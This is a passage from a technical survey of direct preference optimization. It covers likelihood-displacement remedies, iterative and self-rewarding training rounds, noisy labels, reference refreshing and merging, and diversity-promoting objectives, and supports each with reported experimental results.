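$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\left[-\log \sigma\left(\text{margin} - \lambda \max\left(0,\ \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

The extra term is zero unless the chosen answer has become less likely than it was under the reference. Because the term is inside the logistic function, a large enough margin can still outweigh it. A simpler option is to add a supervised loss on the chosen answer, as ORPO does. A large margin does not weaken this loss.

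Both work as intended. In experiments by Yuan, Zeng and colleagues on Reddit summaries, the losses with such terms raised the chosen answers' probability, whereas plain DPO lowered it. In the refusal experiment, a likelihood term prevented the drop in refusals. Razin and colleagues got a higher refusal rate by keeping only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar, but discarding the other 95% is drastic. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs and changing how the model trains on them. Its method, MixDPO, scored higher than both DPO-Positive and an added likelihood term on UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B.

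Im and colleagues' N-DPO instead penalises any change in the combined probability of the two answers, averaged per token, so the chosen answer can gain only what the rejected one loses. They report that this greatly reduced displacement, mainly by restoring the probability of the few tokens that had fallen furthest, and raised AlpacaEval 2 scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by more than 20% in relative terms. Changing the divergence can also help. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) derives a condition that a divergence must meet to prevent displacement, though meeting it may not be enough. SquaredPO, a loss based on this condition, performed about as well as DPO and held up better under long training, but the main tests used one model and one dataset.

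Weakening the push against rejected answers could make DPO generalise less well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that late in training this push affects behaviour on unfamiliar prompts, and suggests that it may be partly why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues tested several of these terms with a much harsher loss of their own. Their remedy uses a likelihood term, excludes the shared shift from the scores of rejected responses, as in the earlier intervention, and penalises either the shift's length or the largest boost it gives to any token. The table shows Llama-2 on the driving data after three times the original training.

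| Added to the per-token ranking loss | Lost probability that went to one token | Broken samples |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term | 71% | 2% |
| N-DPO penalty | 78% | 18% |
| DPO-Positive penalty | 81% | 24% |
| Likelihood term, hidden shift and penalty on the largest boost | 20% | 6–12% |

Only the full remedy prevented a dominant token from forming, and it barely affected ranking accuracy. Yet the likelihood term alone produced the fewest broken samples. Li and colleagues explain that the dominant token can move to positions after the end of the answer, where the likelihood term has no effect and a reader would rarely see it. This weakness is fairly harmless while the token stays there.

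On UltraFeedback, the likelihood term seems to account for most of the remedy's performance. With that term alone, the model's text beat the base model's on 64% of prompts, compared with 65% for the full remedy and 66% to 68% for ordinary DPO. When Li and colleagues cut the term's weight in their remedy to a tenth, the figure fell to 52%. When they hid and penalised the shift without any likelihood term, it was 17%. Controlling the shift can stop a model from repeating one token, but it doesn't keep the rest of the text good.

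With still longer training, even the first of those benefits became less certain. When two OLMo models were trained for six times the original budget with a penalty on the shift, much of the lost probability moved to punctuation and early endings instead. Adding a penalty on the remainder $r_t$ solved this for OLMo-3, but OLMo-2 then repeated families of related words.

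## Experiments with repeated rounds and with the sampling of training pairs

In theory, a second round of preference training helps only if something has changed since the first, such as the labels, the answers being compared or the reference. In experiments with language models, the first two rounds usually help, but most runs level off or get worse by the third or fourth. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this.

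### The first iterative results

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model labels its own training data. Llama 2 70B first went through supervised fine-tuning, partly on examples of how to grade answers. In each round it then wrote four answers to each new prompt, graded them out of 5, and trained with DPO on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 9.9% before DPO to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Its grading also improved slightly, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs instead of 78.7%. But its answers more than doubled in length, and these win rates are not adjusted for length, so some of the gain may come from AlpacaEval's judge favouring longer answers.

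*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) applied the same idea to problems with known answers. The chat version of Llama 2 70B generated 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems, and correct solutions were paired with wrong ones. The previous round's model served as the reference, and the loss added a likelihood term on the chosen solution. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over four rounds. Without the likelihood term, the first round reached 61.8%.

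A single round on twice as many pairs from the starting model reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two rounds. Sampling from the improved model therefore seems to help more than taking extra samples from the starting model, although the second round also used a refreshed reference.

### Runs that continued until the gains stopped

Later studies tested how long the gains last. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran the self-rewarding loop for four rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a baseline for its method. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DICE, which ranks new answers by the implicit rewards of a model already trained with DPO. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (Jiao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) trained models on mathematics problems, treating a model's most common final answer as correct.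 *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) labelled answers with a separate reward model and flipped 10% of the labels at random to imitate noisy data.

| Study and model | Measure (%) | Before | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, self-rewarding baseline | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 22.9 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 | |
| Chen and colleagues, Zephyr 7B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 14.0 | | |
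| Chen and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 20.6 | | |
| Fu and Xue, ordinary iterative DPO, Llama 3.2 3B | Win rate against the SFT model | 50.0 | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | | |
| Jiao and colleagues, Mathstral 7B | MATH accuracy | 66.7 | 67.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | | |
| Jiao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | MATH accuracy | 55.0 | 55.9 | 56.6 | 57.0 | 57.4 | 57.8 |

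Some runs were still improving in their third round. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which penalises length, a 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 29.4% after one round to 42.1% after two and 50.5% after three, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell. Different skills can also peak at different times. *ImProver 2* (2026) trained a model to restructure mathematical proofs, and the model scored best on dependencies after two rounds and on length and modularity after three.

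A policy can keep changing after its score goes flat. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested whether traits such as "bliss" grow stronger over repeated cycles of DPO. When each cycle continued from the previous model, the traits grew, in some runs to an extreme, and the model's sentences became much shorter. In a second setup, where cycles did not continue from the previous model, the traits grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each cycle, and they stopped growing after two cycles.

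### Problems that no longer give useful pairs

When a program checks the answers, a problem produces a training pair only if the model's samples include both a right and a wrong solution. If the model solves the problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of getting both in $N$ attempts is

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

With 30 attempts, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time has a 96% chance of producing a pair. At 99% the chance drops to 26%, and at 99.9% to 3%. The same figures apply to problems that the model fails 90%, 99% or 99.9% of the time, so very easy and very hard problems mostly drop out of the training data.

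*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* reports that on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the number of training pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the model no longer gave wrong answers to many questions. Accuracy gains also shrank, from 7.0 points to 1.4 and then 0.5. The third-round figures were this low even though the team had raised the sampling temperature for that round, which makes answers more varied and mistakes more common.

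On GSM8K, however, the number of pairs stayed between 55,000 and 60,000 per round while the gains fell from 17.5 points to 0.5. Some pairs repeated a wrong solution, because the procedure took ten pairs from each problem and reused the same wrong solution if there was only one. Very hard problems should still have supplied pairs, because the team added a human-written solution to the correct ones for every problem. A shortage of pairs is therefore a plausible explanation for the plateau on ARC but a less complete one for GSM8K.

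Jiao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 about 160,000 new problems in each of five rounds, and its accuracy rose every time. Mathstral trained on the same 300,000 problems in every round and stopped improving after two. The researchers believe Llama kept improving because its problems were new, since a fresh set is more likely to contain problems of medium difficulty.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the two series used different models and different sources of problems, and Mathstral started 12 points higher. After three rounds, Llama had gained 2.0 points and Mathstral 1.5. With 5,000 test problems, the standard error of each score is about 0.7 points, so the two series had hardly diverged when the team stopped training Mathstral. The evidence that new problems help rests mainly on Llama's small gains in rounds four and five. A convincing test would train one model twice, with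 and without new problems, but neither this study nor the DICE experiments did so. Chen and colleagues reused the same prompts in every round and suspect that this contributed to their third-round drop.

*ImProver 2* gives a similar explanation, but for the answers rather than the problems. Once the model has learned the most common and effective ways to restructure a proof, it finds fewer new ones in later rounds and trains on narrower or noisier examples. This explanation is an interpretation of the score curves and was not tested in a separate experiment.

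### Labels that stop improving

A model that grades its own answers may improve faster at writing them than at judging them. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tested this by training the model to judge as well. In the first two rounds, DPO used pairs of the model's judgements as well as pairs of its answers. The resulting model gained 4.0 points in round four, reaching 39.4%, while the ordinary self-rewarding model gained 0.6. The two were 0.6 points apart after round three, so the evidence that the judge causes the plateau comes from one round of one run.

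Code makes the quality of labels easier to measure. Jiao and colleagues had a model invent test inputs for programming problems and treated the most common output of the model's own programs as correct. They checked these tests against known solutions and found that 62.7% were right in the first round and about 66.8% in the next two. The labels had stopped improving by the third round, but accuracy on the APPS benchmark still rose from 18.0% to 19.1%, perhaps because the team had added new problems.

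Bad labels can still make a round lower the model's accuracy. When the team cut the number of invented tests per problem from about ten to at most the number in the original dataset, which averages five, accuracy after one round was 14.8%, down from 17.4% with the larger set and below the 15.4% the model scored before preference training. With fewer tests, more faulty programs were presumably labelled correct.

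Fu and Xue provide the cleanest evidence across rounds. They kept the model, prompts and training procedure the same and changed only the share of labels they flipped. The table shows win rates against the SFT model, and its last column gives the results with their remedy, a merged reference.

| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
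| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

Ordinary iterative DPO improved in every round with clean labels, but with 10% or 30% of labels flipped, it improved for two rounds and then got worse. Wrong labels are therefore a cause of the third-round decline in this setting, and no other proposed cause has equally direct support. The gains shrank from 8.2 points to 3.8 and 1.9 even with clean labels, so wrong labels don't explain the slowdown.

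Random flips also do less harm than the mistakes of a real judge. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the better answer still wins most comparisons of the same kind, and with enough data the mistakes average out. But if a judge always prefers longer answers, the model only learns that preference more thoroughly with more data.

### Reusing the model's implicit rewards

DICE takes self-labelling further by using neither a judge nor a reward model. In each round, the current policy writes 16 answers to a prompt. DICE scores each answer by how much more likely it is under the current policy than under the previous reference, subtracts a penalty for length, and pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers, these implicit rewards agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a conventional reward model trained on the same preference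 data.

The mathematics suggests a limit. Ignore the length penalty and suppose that the labels follow Bradley–Terry with the implicit reward as the true one. The reward in round $t$ is β times the difference between the log-probabilities of the last two policies, and the last policy is also the new reference. The formula for the optimum then gives

$$\log \pi_t = 2\log \pi_{t-1} - \log \pi_{t-2} + \text{constant}$$

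Each round repeats the step that the first DPO training took. If that training made one answer ten times as likely relative to another, the next round raises that to 100 times and the one after to 1,000, whether or not the preference was correct. The new labels add no outside information about what people want. They can still help because they extend the old preferences to answers missing from the original data, which probably explains the gains in the first two rounds.

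DICE treats the best answer as certain to be preferred, so real updates can be even more aggressive than in this idealised calculation. Both models dropped about seven points in the third round, which fits this explanation, but a model that judged answers by prompting instead of with implicit rewards also got worse in its third round.

### Chosen and rejected answers that grow alike

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to the training pairs. When both answers come from the same improving model, the rejected answer gets better along with the chosen one. In their self-rewarding runs with Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the scores GPT-4o mini gave the two answers shrank to a ninth of its original size over four rounds. The hidden states of the two answers also became more similar.

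More samples would do little to restore the difference. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of seven answers are on average 2.7 standard deviations apart, and the best and worst of 1,000 are only 6.5 apart. Sampling 1,000 answers instead of seven would therefore compensate if the spread of scores fell by a little more than half, but not if it fell ninefold.

Wang and colleagues argue that similar answers leave DPO with nothing to learn. They prove that the difference between the two answers' gradients is at most a constant times the distance between their internal representations, so the update should vanish as the answers converge. But the constant depends on the pair, so a small distance doesn't guarantee a small update. The likelihood-displacement experiments showed a different problem, that training on similar answers can lower the probability of both.

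Their remedy draws on models from different times:

- **Past.** The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model grades all of them. Its own best answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the rejected one.
- **Future.** DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model, which writes seven more answers. If the best of these beats the chosen answer, it takes its place. The current model then trains on the improved pairs.

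Each round with both steps needs two DPO runs, so Wang and colleagues compared two such rounds with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. The two rounds scored 27.9% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and the four ordinary rounds scored 19.9%. Four rounds with only the past model reached 25.7%, so most of the benefit came from the old rejected answers. The gain was 12.5 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 3.1 for Llama 3.1 70B and practically nothing for Llama 3.2 3B.

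Pairing against weaker answers clearly helps here, but the experiment doesn't show why. Using old rejected answers at once makes the two answers less similar, widens the difference in their quality and makes it easier for the judge to pick the better one. Improvement still plateaued with the past model alone, with gains of 6.6, 3.8 and 1.0 points in rounds two to four. Ordinary self-rewarding gained 2.4 points in its fourth round, despite the shrinking difference between its answers. Growing similarity accompanies the slowdown, but no one has isolated it as the cause.

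The quality of the grader matters in both ordinary and Temporal Self-Rewarding. Both improved substantially when a separate 13-billion-parameter grading model replaced self-grading, while a 6-billion-parameter version gave about the same results as self-grading.

### A reference that no longer fits

The remaining explanation is that the policy has moved away from the reference. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* argues that the KL divergence from a fixed reference can become arbitrarily large when later training pairs favour answers that the reference almost never gives. This argument supports updating the reference but doesn't measure how much the old one held training back.

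Chen and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by continuing to train their models on old UltraFeedback pairs, once with a fixed reference and once with a reference refreshed after each round. The table compares their length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores with those of DICE, which also refreshes the reference but adds new answers.

| Training pairs | Reference | Zephyr, round 1 | Zephyr, round 2 | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 |
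|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Fixed | 13.4 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| Old | Refreshed | 13.4 | 4.6 | 22.3 | 22.5 |
| New and old (DICE) | Refreshed | 19.0 | 20.7 | 25.1 | 27.6 |

Refreshing the reference changed the scores by at most about two points and didn't stop Zephyr from deteriorating in the second round. The outdated reference was therefore not the main problem when training on old pairs. The comparison doesn't show what effect refreshing has when the answers are also new.

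*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) compares a refreshed reference with a fixed one, using new answers in each round. The models solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. Refreshing the reference gave better results on the kinds of problem used in training. The paper presents the choice as a trade-off, because a stronger tie to the initial model is known to reduce forgetting on other tasks. Refreshing also loosens the total constraint, so the gain doesn't prove that the old reference had become unsuitable. A lower β might have produced some of the gain, though the experiments with reference resets suggest it wouldn't have produced all of it.

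### Merging models between rounds

Fu and Xue think that a full refresh causes trouble of its own. If noisy labels have damaged one round's model, using it as the next reference carries the damage forward. Their method, TPMM-DPO, instead builds the reference by averaging the parameters of all the models so far, including the SFT model:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} = \sum_t \alpha_t\, \theta^{(t)}, \qquad \alpha = \text{softmax}(w)$$

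The parameters of the old models stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights $w$ so that the merged model gives chosen answers a higher probability than rejected ones. An entropy bonus keeps $\alpha$ from settling on a single model. Merging retains some of the original reference, as does the partial refresh in the theory of repeated rounds, but it averages parameters instead of log-probabilities.

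With 10% of labels flipped, the win rate after three rounds was 59.7% with the latest model as the reference, 63.7% with an equal average and 68.4% with learned weights. Without the entropy bonus, the weights settled on one model and the win rate was 63.0%.

The results are stronger evidence that the merged reference helps than that it helps by stopping noise from accumulating. If that were the main reason, it should make little difference with clean labels. But it raised the third-round win rate by 6.9 points with clean labels, 8.7 points with 10% of labels flipped and 5.7 points with 30% flipped. The merged reference probably helps in some other way too, perhaps by limiting how far the policy moves in total. rDPO, which leaves the reference alone and corrects the loss for the expected share of wrong labels, reached 65.9% with 10% of labels flipped. All of these results come from one 3-billion-parameter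 model trained on one dataset.

Anyone reproducing such experiments should check whether a large β tightens or loosens the constraint. Fu and Xue warn in their background section that a large β can let the policy move too far from the reference, but in the loss they print, a large β keeps the policy closer to it. The analysis of blended references used β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so there a large β does loosen the constraint.

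### Fresh, old and mixed pairs

Training on new answers from the current policy has the most consistent support of any remedy. In the comparison above, a second round on old pairs alone raised Llama 3's score by less than a point and lowered Zephyr's by more than eight. A second round of DICE, with new answers, improved both models.

Chen and colleagues varied the share of old UltraFeedback pairs in each round's data. The table gives the best score over two rounds on AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical prompts.

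| Share of old pairs | Zephyr: AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr: Arena-Hard | Llama 3: AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.9 | 17.6 | 26.9 | 39.1 |
| 10% | – | – | 27.6 | 39.1 |
| 25% | 17.9 | 16.1 | 24.8 | 33.3 |
| 50% | 20.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 | 32.2 |
| 75% | 16.9 | 14.9 | 22.6 | 27.4 |
| 100% | 13.4 | 13.0 | 22.5 | 24.5 |

Training on old pairs alone gave the worst results in every column. Adding some old pairs to the new ones helped Zephyr slightly and made almost no difference to Llama 3, whose own answers were already better. The new pairs gave better results even though the model itself had labelled them, whereas GPT-4 had labelled the old ones. But both models had already trained on the old pairs, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of off-policy answers from that of repetition.

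Sampling new answers isn't enough to improve the model if the labels favour longer answers. In Zephyr's first round, training on new pairs without the length penalty gave a length-controlled score of 13.3%, no better than training on old pairs. Adding the penalty raised the score to 18.9%, but doubling it lowered the score to 14.4% and cut the average answer from 2,109 characters to 876.

### Choosing pairs by quality and contrast

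Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, work out how the choice of pairs affects a single training step. Let $W(y)$ be the share of comparisons that answer $y$ wins against the opponents it meets in the data, and $W_\theta(y)$ the share that the policy's implicit rewards predict. For a small step size η, and ignoring any effect of one answer on another, the implicit reward changes by

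$$\Delta u(y) \approx 2\eta\, p(y)\,\big[W(y) - W_\theta(y)\big] \left(\frac{\partial u(y)}{\partial \theta}\right)^2$$

where $p(y)$ measures how often the answer appears. Right after a reference refresh, every implicit reward is zero and $W_\theta(y)$ is one half. An answer therefore becomes more likely only if it wins more than half its comparisons. Suppose a good answer beats weak opponents 90% of the time and excellent ones 30% of the time. Pairs with weak opponents raise its probability, and pairs with excellent ones lower it. An answer that never appears doesn't change at all.

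The formula gives two reasons to sample better answers. They appear more often, which increases $p(y)$, and they win more often against a given set of opponents. It also explains why strongly contrasting pairs are appealing, such as the best of several samples paired with the worst or with an answer from an older model. If preferences follow Bradley–Terry and training runs to its optimum, the choice of pairs makes no difference as long as they cover every answer. In practice, training stops before the optimum and the pairs cover few answers, so the size and direction of individual steps matter.

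Kim and colleagues tested the prediction on a language model. After one step on a single pair, the chosen answer became more likely, the rejected one less likely, and unrelated answers barely changed. An answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, an effect the formula leaves out. After one step on a whole dataset, many chosen answers became less likely, which they attribute partly to related answers changing each other's probabilities. The formula therefore predicts the results of training on isolated pairs better than those of full training runs.

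### Exploration

A policy trained only on its own current samples can't learn about answers it no longer gives. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* treats this as the usual reinforcement learning trade-off between exploiting known good answers and exploring for better ones. One policy concentrates on the best answers found so far, and a second explores. In practice, the exploratory answers can come from older checkpoints, a higher sampling temperature, or drawing many samples and keeping the best and the worst.

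In experiments with older checkpoints, accuracy on MATH was 51.2% with samples from a mixture of models and 49.5% with samples from the current model alone. The gain is modest, but it is in the same direction as the results in Temporal Self-Rewarding, where the rejected answers came from an older model.

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), a method from 2024, builds exploration into the loss instead. It adds a small multiple of $\log \pi_\theta(\tilde y \mid x)$ to the DPO loss, where $\tilde y$ is an answer sampled from the reference, so training lowers the probability of answers that the reference already gives. Averaged over such answers, the added term is a constant minus a multiple of the forward KL, so minimising it increases the divergence that a forward KL penalty would reduce. This makes the policy more likely to produce answers that the reference rarely gives, but many of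 those are rare because they are bad, so the next round's labels must be accurate enough to separate them from the good ones.

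## Experiments with objectives that reward variety

XPO makes rare answers more likely whether they are good or bad. Other methods try to do this only for good answers, by changing the training pairs, the penalty, the reward or the distribution the policy has to match. Most increase variety, but the claim that quality stays the same often holds for only some of a paper's results.

### Pairing rare good answers with common poor ones

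*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss and changes only the choice of preference pairs. Its method, DivPO, samples many answers to a prompt and scores them with a reward model. A threshold ρ, given as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest scores, defines a good set near the top and a poor set near the bottom. DivPO takes the rarest answer in the good set as the chosen one and the most common answer in the poor set as the rejected one.

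Suppose the prompt asks for the name of a novel's heroine, and the model gives these answers:

| Answer | Reward | Probability under the model |
|---|---|---|
| Emma | 1.0 | 30% |
| Clara | 0.9 | 10% |
| Ottilie | 0.8 | 1% |
| Sarah | 0.6 | 20% |
| The girl | 0.2 | 15% |
| Xqzt | 0.0 | 0.1% |

With ρ = 30%, the good set contains every answer with a reward of at least 0.7, and the poor set every answer with a reward of at most 0.3. DivPO therefore uses "Ottilie" as the chosen answer and "The girl" as the rejected one. Many DPO pipelines use the best and worst answers instead, which here are "Emma" and "Xqzt". At ρ = 0 DivPO does the same, and at ρ = 50% every answer falls into one of the sets. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried two other definitions of rarity, one based on how often an answer's words appear in the other answers and one that asks a language model to pick the most unusual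 answer.

The choice of rejected answer may matter as much as the choice of preferred answer. DivPO mostly lowers the probability of common answers, which should reduce the squeezing effect that comes from lowering the probability of unlikely ones.

Lanchantin and colleagues first tested DivPO on a single prompt that asks for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and sampled 10,000 outputs from each model. They measured variety as the number of distinct values divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes. The last column is the product of the two percentages, which estimates how many distinct values each model produced. In the online runs, the model being trained generates new pairs at every step.

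| | Valid outputs | Distinct values / valid outputs | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.5% | 24.1% | 1,100 |
| DPO | 99.3% | 20.4% | 2,000 |
| DPO, online | 100.0% | 8.5% | 850 |
| DivPO (word frequency) | 98.7% | 45.0% | 4,400 |
| DivPO (word frequency), online | 99.8% | 54.1% | 5,400 |

The abstract's figure of 45.6% more diverse attributes is the difference in percentage points between online DivPO's 54.1% and online DPO's 8.5%, so online DivPO produced more than six times as many distinct values. Offline DPO's apparent loss of variety is less certain, because the original model's share of distinct values comes from less than half as many valid outputs, and that share usually falls as the number of outputs grows.

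The measure counts distinct values, which aren't necessarily distinct ideas. For example, it counts a misspelt name as a new name, and "marine biologist" and "coral reef biologist" as two occupations. All the methods got similar scores from a reward model, but those scores are probably a poor measure of the quality of a name and a job title.

In the second task, the model lists five words for a story with a given title. The table shows results for 16 answers per title, with rarity defined by the model's own probabilities. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the reward model ArmoRM scored the trained model's answer above the original model's.

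| | Distinct words (maximum 80) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, ρ = 1% | 26.2 | 87.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 44.4 | 75.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 40% | 64.6 | 53.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 39.7% |

The abstract reports 74.6% more story diversity at "similar win rates", but that figure comes from the row with ρ = 30%, where the win rate is 16 points below DPO's. At ρ = 10%, where the win rates are about equal, DivPO produced 10% more distinct words than DPO. DivPO with ρ = 30% still beat the original model on both measures, which DPO did not. Lanchantin and colleagues also varied DPO's β and the original model's sampling temperature, and found that DivPO had at least as much variety as any baseline at the same quality score.

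ArmoRM also scored the answers used to build the training pairs, so the quality figures don't come from an independent judge. Some of the improvement over the original model comes from producing answers of the required length more often, because the evaluation gives a score of zero to any answer that doesn't have exactly five words.

The gains shrank when the original Llama model wrote one-paragraph stories using the word lists as prompts. With ρ = 30%, sets of 16 stories contained 15% more distinct words than sets written from DPO's lists, and the reward fell slightly. The printed examples include expressions such as "echoicism" and "luminesce interventions", which count as new words but don't obviously make the stories better.

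### Weighting pairs by how unusual the winner is

DivPO discards most of the answers it samples. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, keep the pairs and multiply each one's loss by the deviation of its chosen answer, $\delta_w$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[-\delta_w \log \sigma(\text{margin})\big]$$

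The deviation is the average distance between an answer and the other answers to the same prompt. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes this as the cosine distance between embeddings. A prompt needs at least three answers, because two answers would always have the same deviation. In the corresponding version of ORPO, the deviation multiplies both the supervised term and the preference term.

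The weight has a large effect when labels conflict. Suppose readers are evenly split between a common story, with a deviation of 0.4, and an unusual one, with a deviation of 0.8. Ordinary DPO would leave the odds between them unchanged from the reference model. With the weights, the unusual story has two thirds of the total, so the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards favour it by two to one. At β = 0.1, this multiplies its odds against the common story by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. If every label favours the same story, the loss still has no minimum, and the weight only changes how fast the policy moves.

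Chung and colleagues trained on Reddit stories, using readers' votes as the measure of quality. Their best model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, was about as varied as the human-written stories in the dataset and similar in quality to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the best instruction-tuned models they examined. They also asked people to compare its stories with those of ordinary DPO and GPT-4o, which gives stronger evidence of quality than a reward model's score alone. The results supported the claim that variety had increased without a loss of quality.

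The method depends on enough answers per prompt. With too few, quality dropped, although Chung and colleagues could fix this by slightly changing the objective or using only high-quality stories. With enough answers, quality was on a par with ordinary DPO and DivPO. The team also tried PPO in pilot runs, but it didn't work on this dataset. They note that a robust reward model is hard to build for something as subjective as fiction.

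*Creative Preference Optimization* goes beyond difference from other answers and adds separate signals for novelty, diversity, surprise and quality to the preference objective.

### Separate weights for entropy and for the reference

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, change the penalty. The reverse KL is the difference between two quantities:

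$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]}_{\text{cross-entropy}} - \underbrace{\big(-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi(y \mid x)]\big)}_{\text{entropy}}$$

The cross-entropy is low when the policy gives answers that the reference considers likely. The entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability widely. In ordinary training, β weights both, so a developer who lowers β to escape the reference also lowers the reward for variety. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight, α:

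$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Taking out a factor of −α turns this into a KL divergence plus a constant, as in the derivation of $\pi^*$, so the optimum is

$$\pi_{\text{soft}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

When α equals β, this is the usual solution. When α is larger, it flattens both the reference's preferences and those in the data.

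Slocum and colleagues use the formula to explain how preference training can make a model express only the majority view. If 80% of people prefer one of two answers and the reference model is neutral between them, DPO at β = 0.1 shifts the odds to a million to one in favour of the majority's answer, so the model gives the answer preferred by the other 20% only once in a million responses.

One of their examples is a question about the best way to reduce income inequality. In an imaginary survey, four answers receive 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. If the rewards reproduce these shares and the reference model gives all four answers equal probability, the ideal policy is as follows.

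| Answer | α = 0.1 (ordinary DPO at β = 0.1) | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 99.996% | 99.2% | 80.7% | 55% |
| Expand education and training | 0.004% | 0.6% | 10.7% | 20% |
| Universal basic income | below 0.001% | 0.1% | 6.0% | 15% |
| Lower taxes on the wealthy | below 0.001% | 0.02% | 2.7% | 10% |

Setting α = 1 reproduces the survey, but that isn't always desirable. In the Anthropic dialogue data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this disagreement is probably random error. Amplifying the majority then removes errors, as taking a vote would. Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α between β and 1.

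The corresponding loss changes a single coefficient in DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\left[-\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The entropy bonus, like DPO's penalty, does not appear in the loss. Raising α trains the policy towards smaller odds between the two answers in a pair. If all the labels agree, the loss has no minimum, as in DPO.

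The optimum is also the ordinary solution raised to the power β/α and rescaled, so Slocum and colleagues describe α/β as a global temperature. It acts on whole answers, whereas the usual sampling temperature acts on each token separately and produces nonsense at high values. The team trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with small adapters, sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, and paired each of three measures of quality with each of three measures of variety. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with different sampling temperatures in all nine pairings, and in six it also beat every other sampling method they tried.

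When asked for stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a sampling temperature of 1.4 it used other names, but one printed story ends in fragments of computer code. With α/β = 2, the new method varied the names and relationships, and the text stayed mostly readable. Quality fell at higher global temperatures, but the answers never became mostly nonsense, even at the highest settings.

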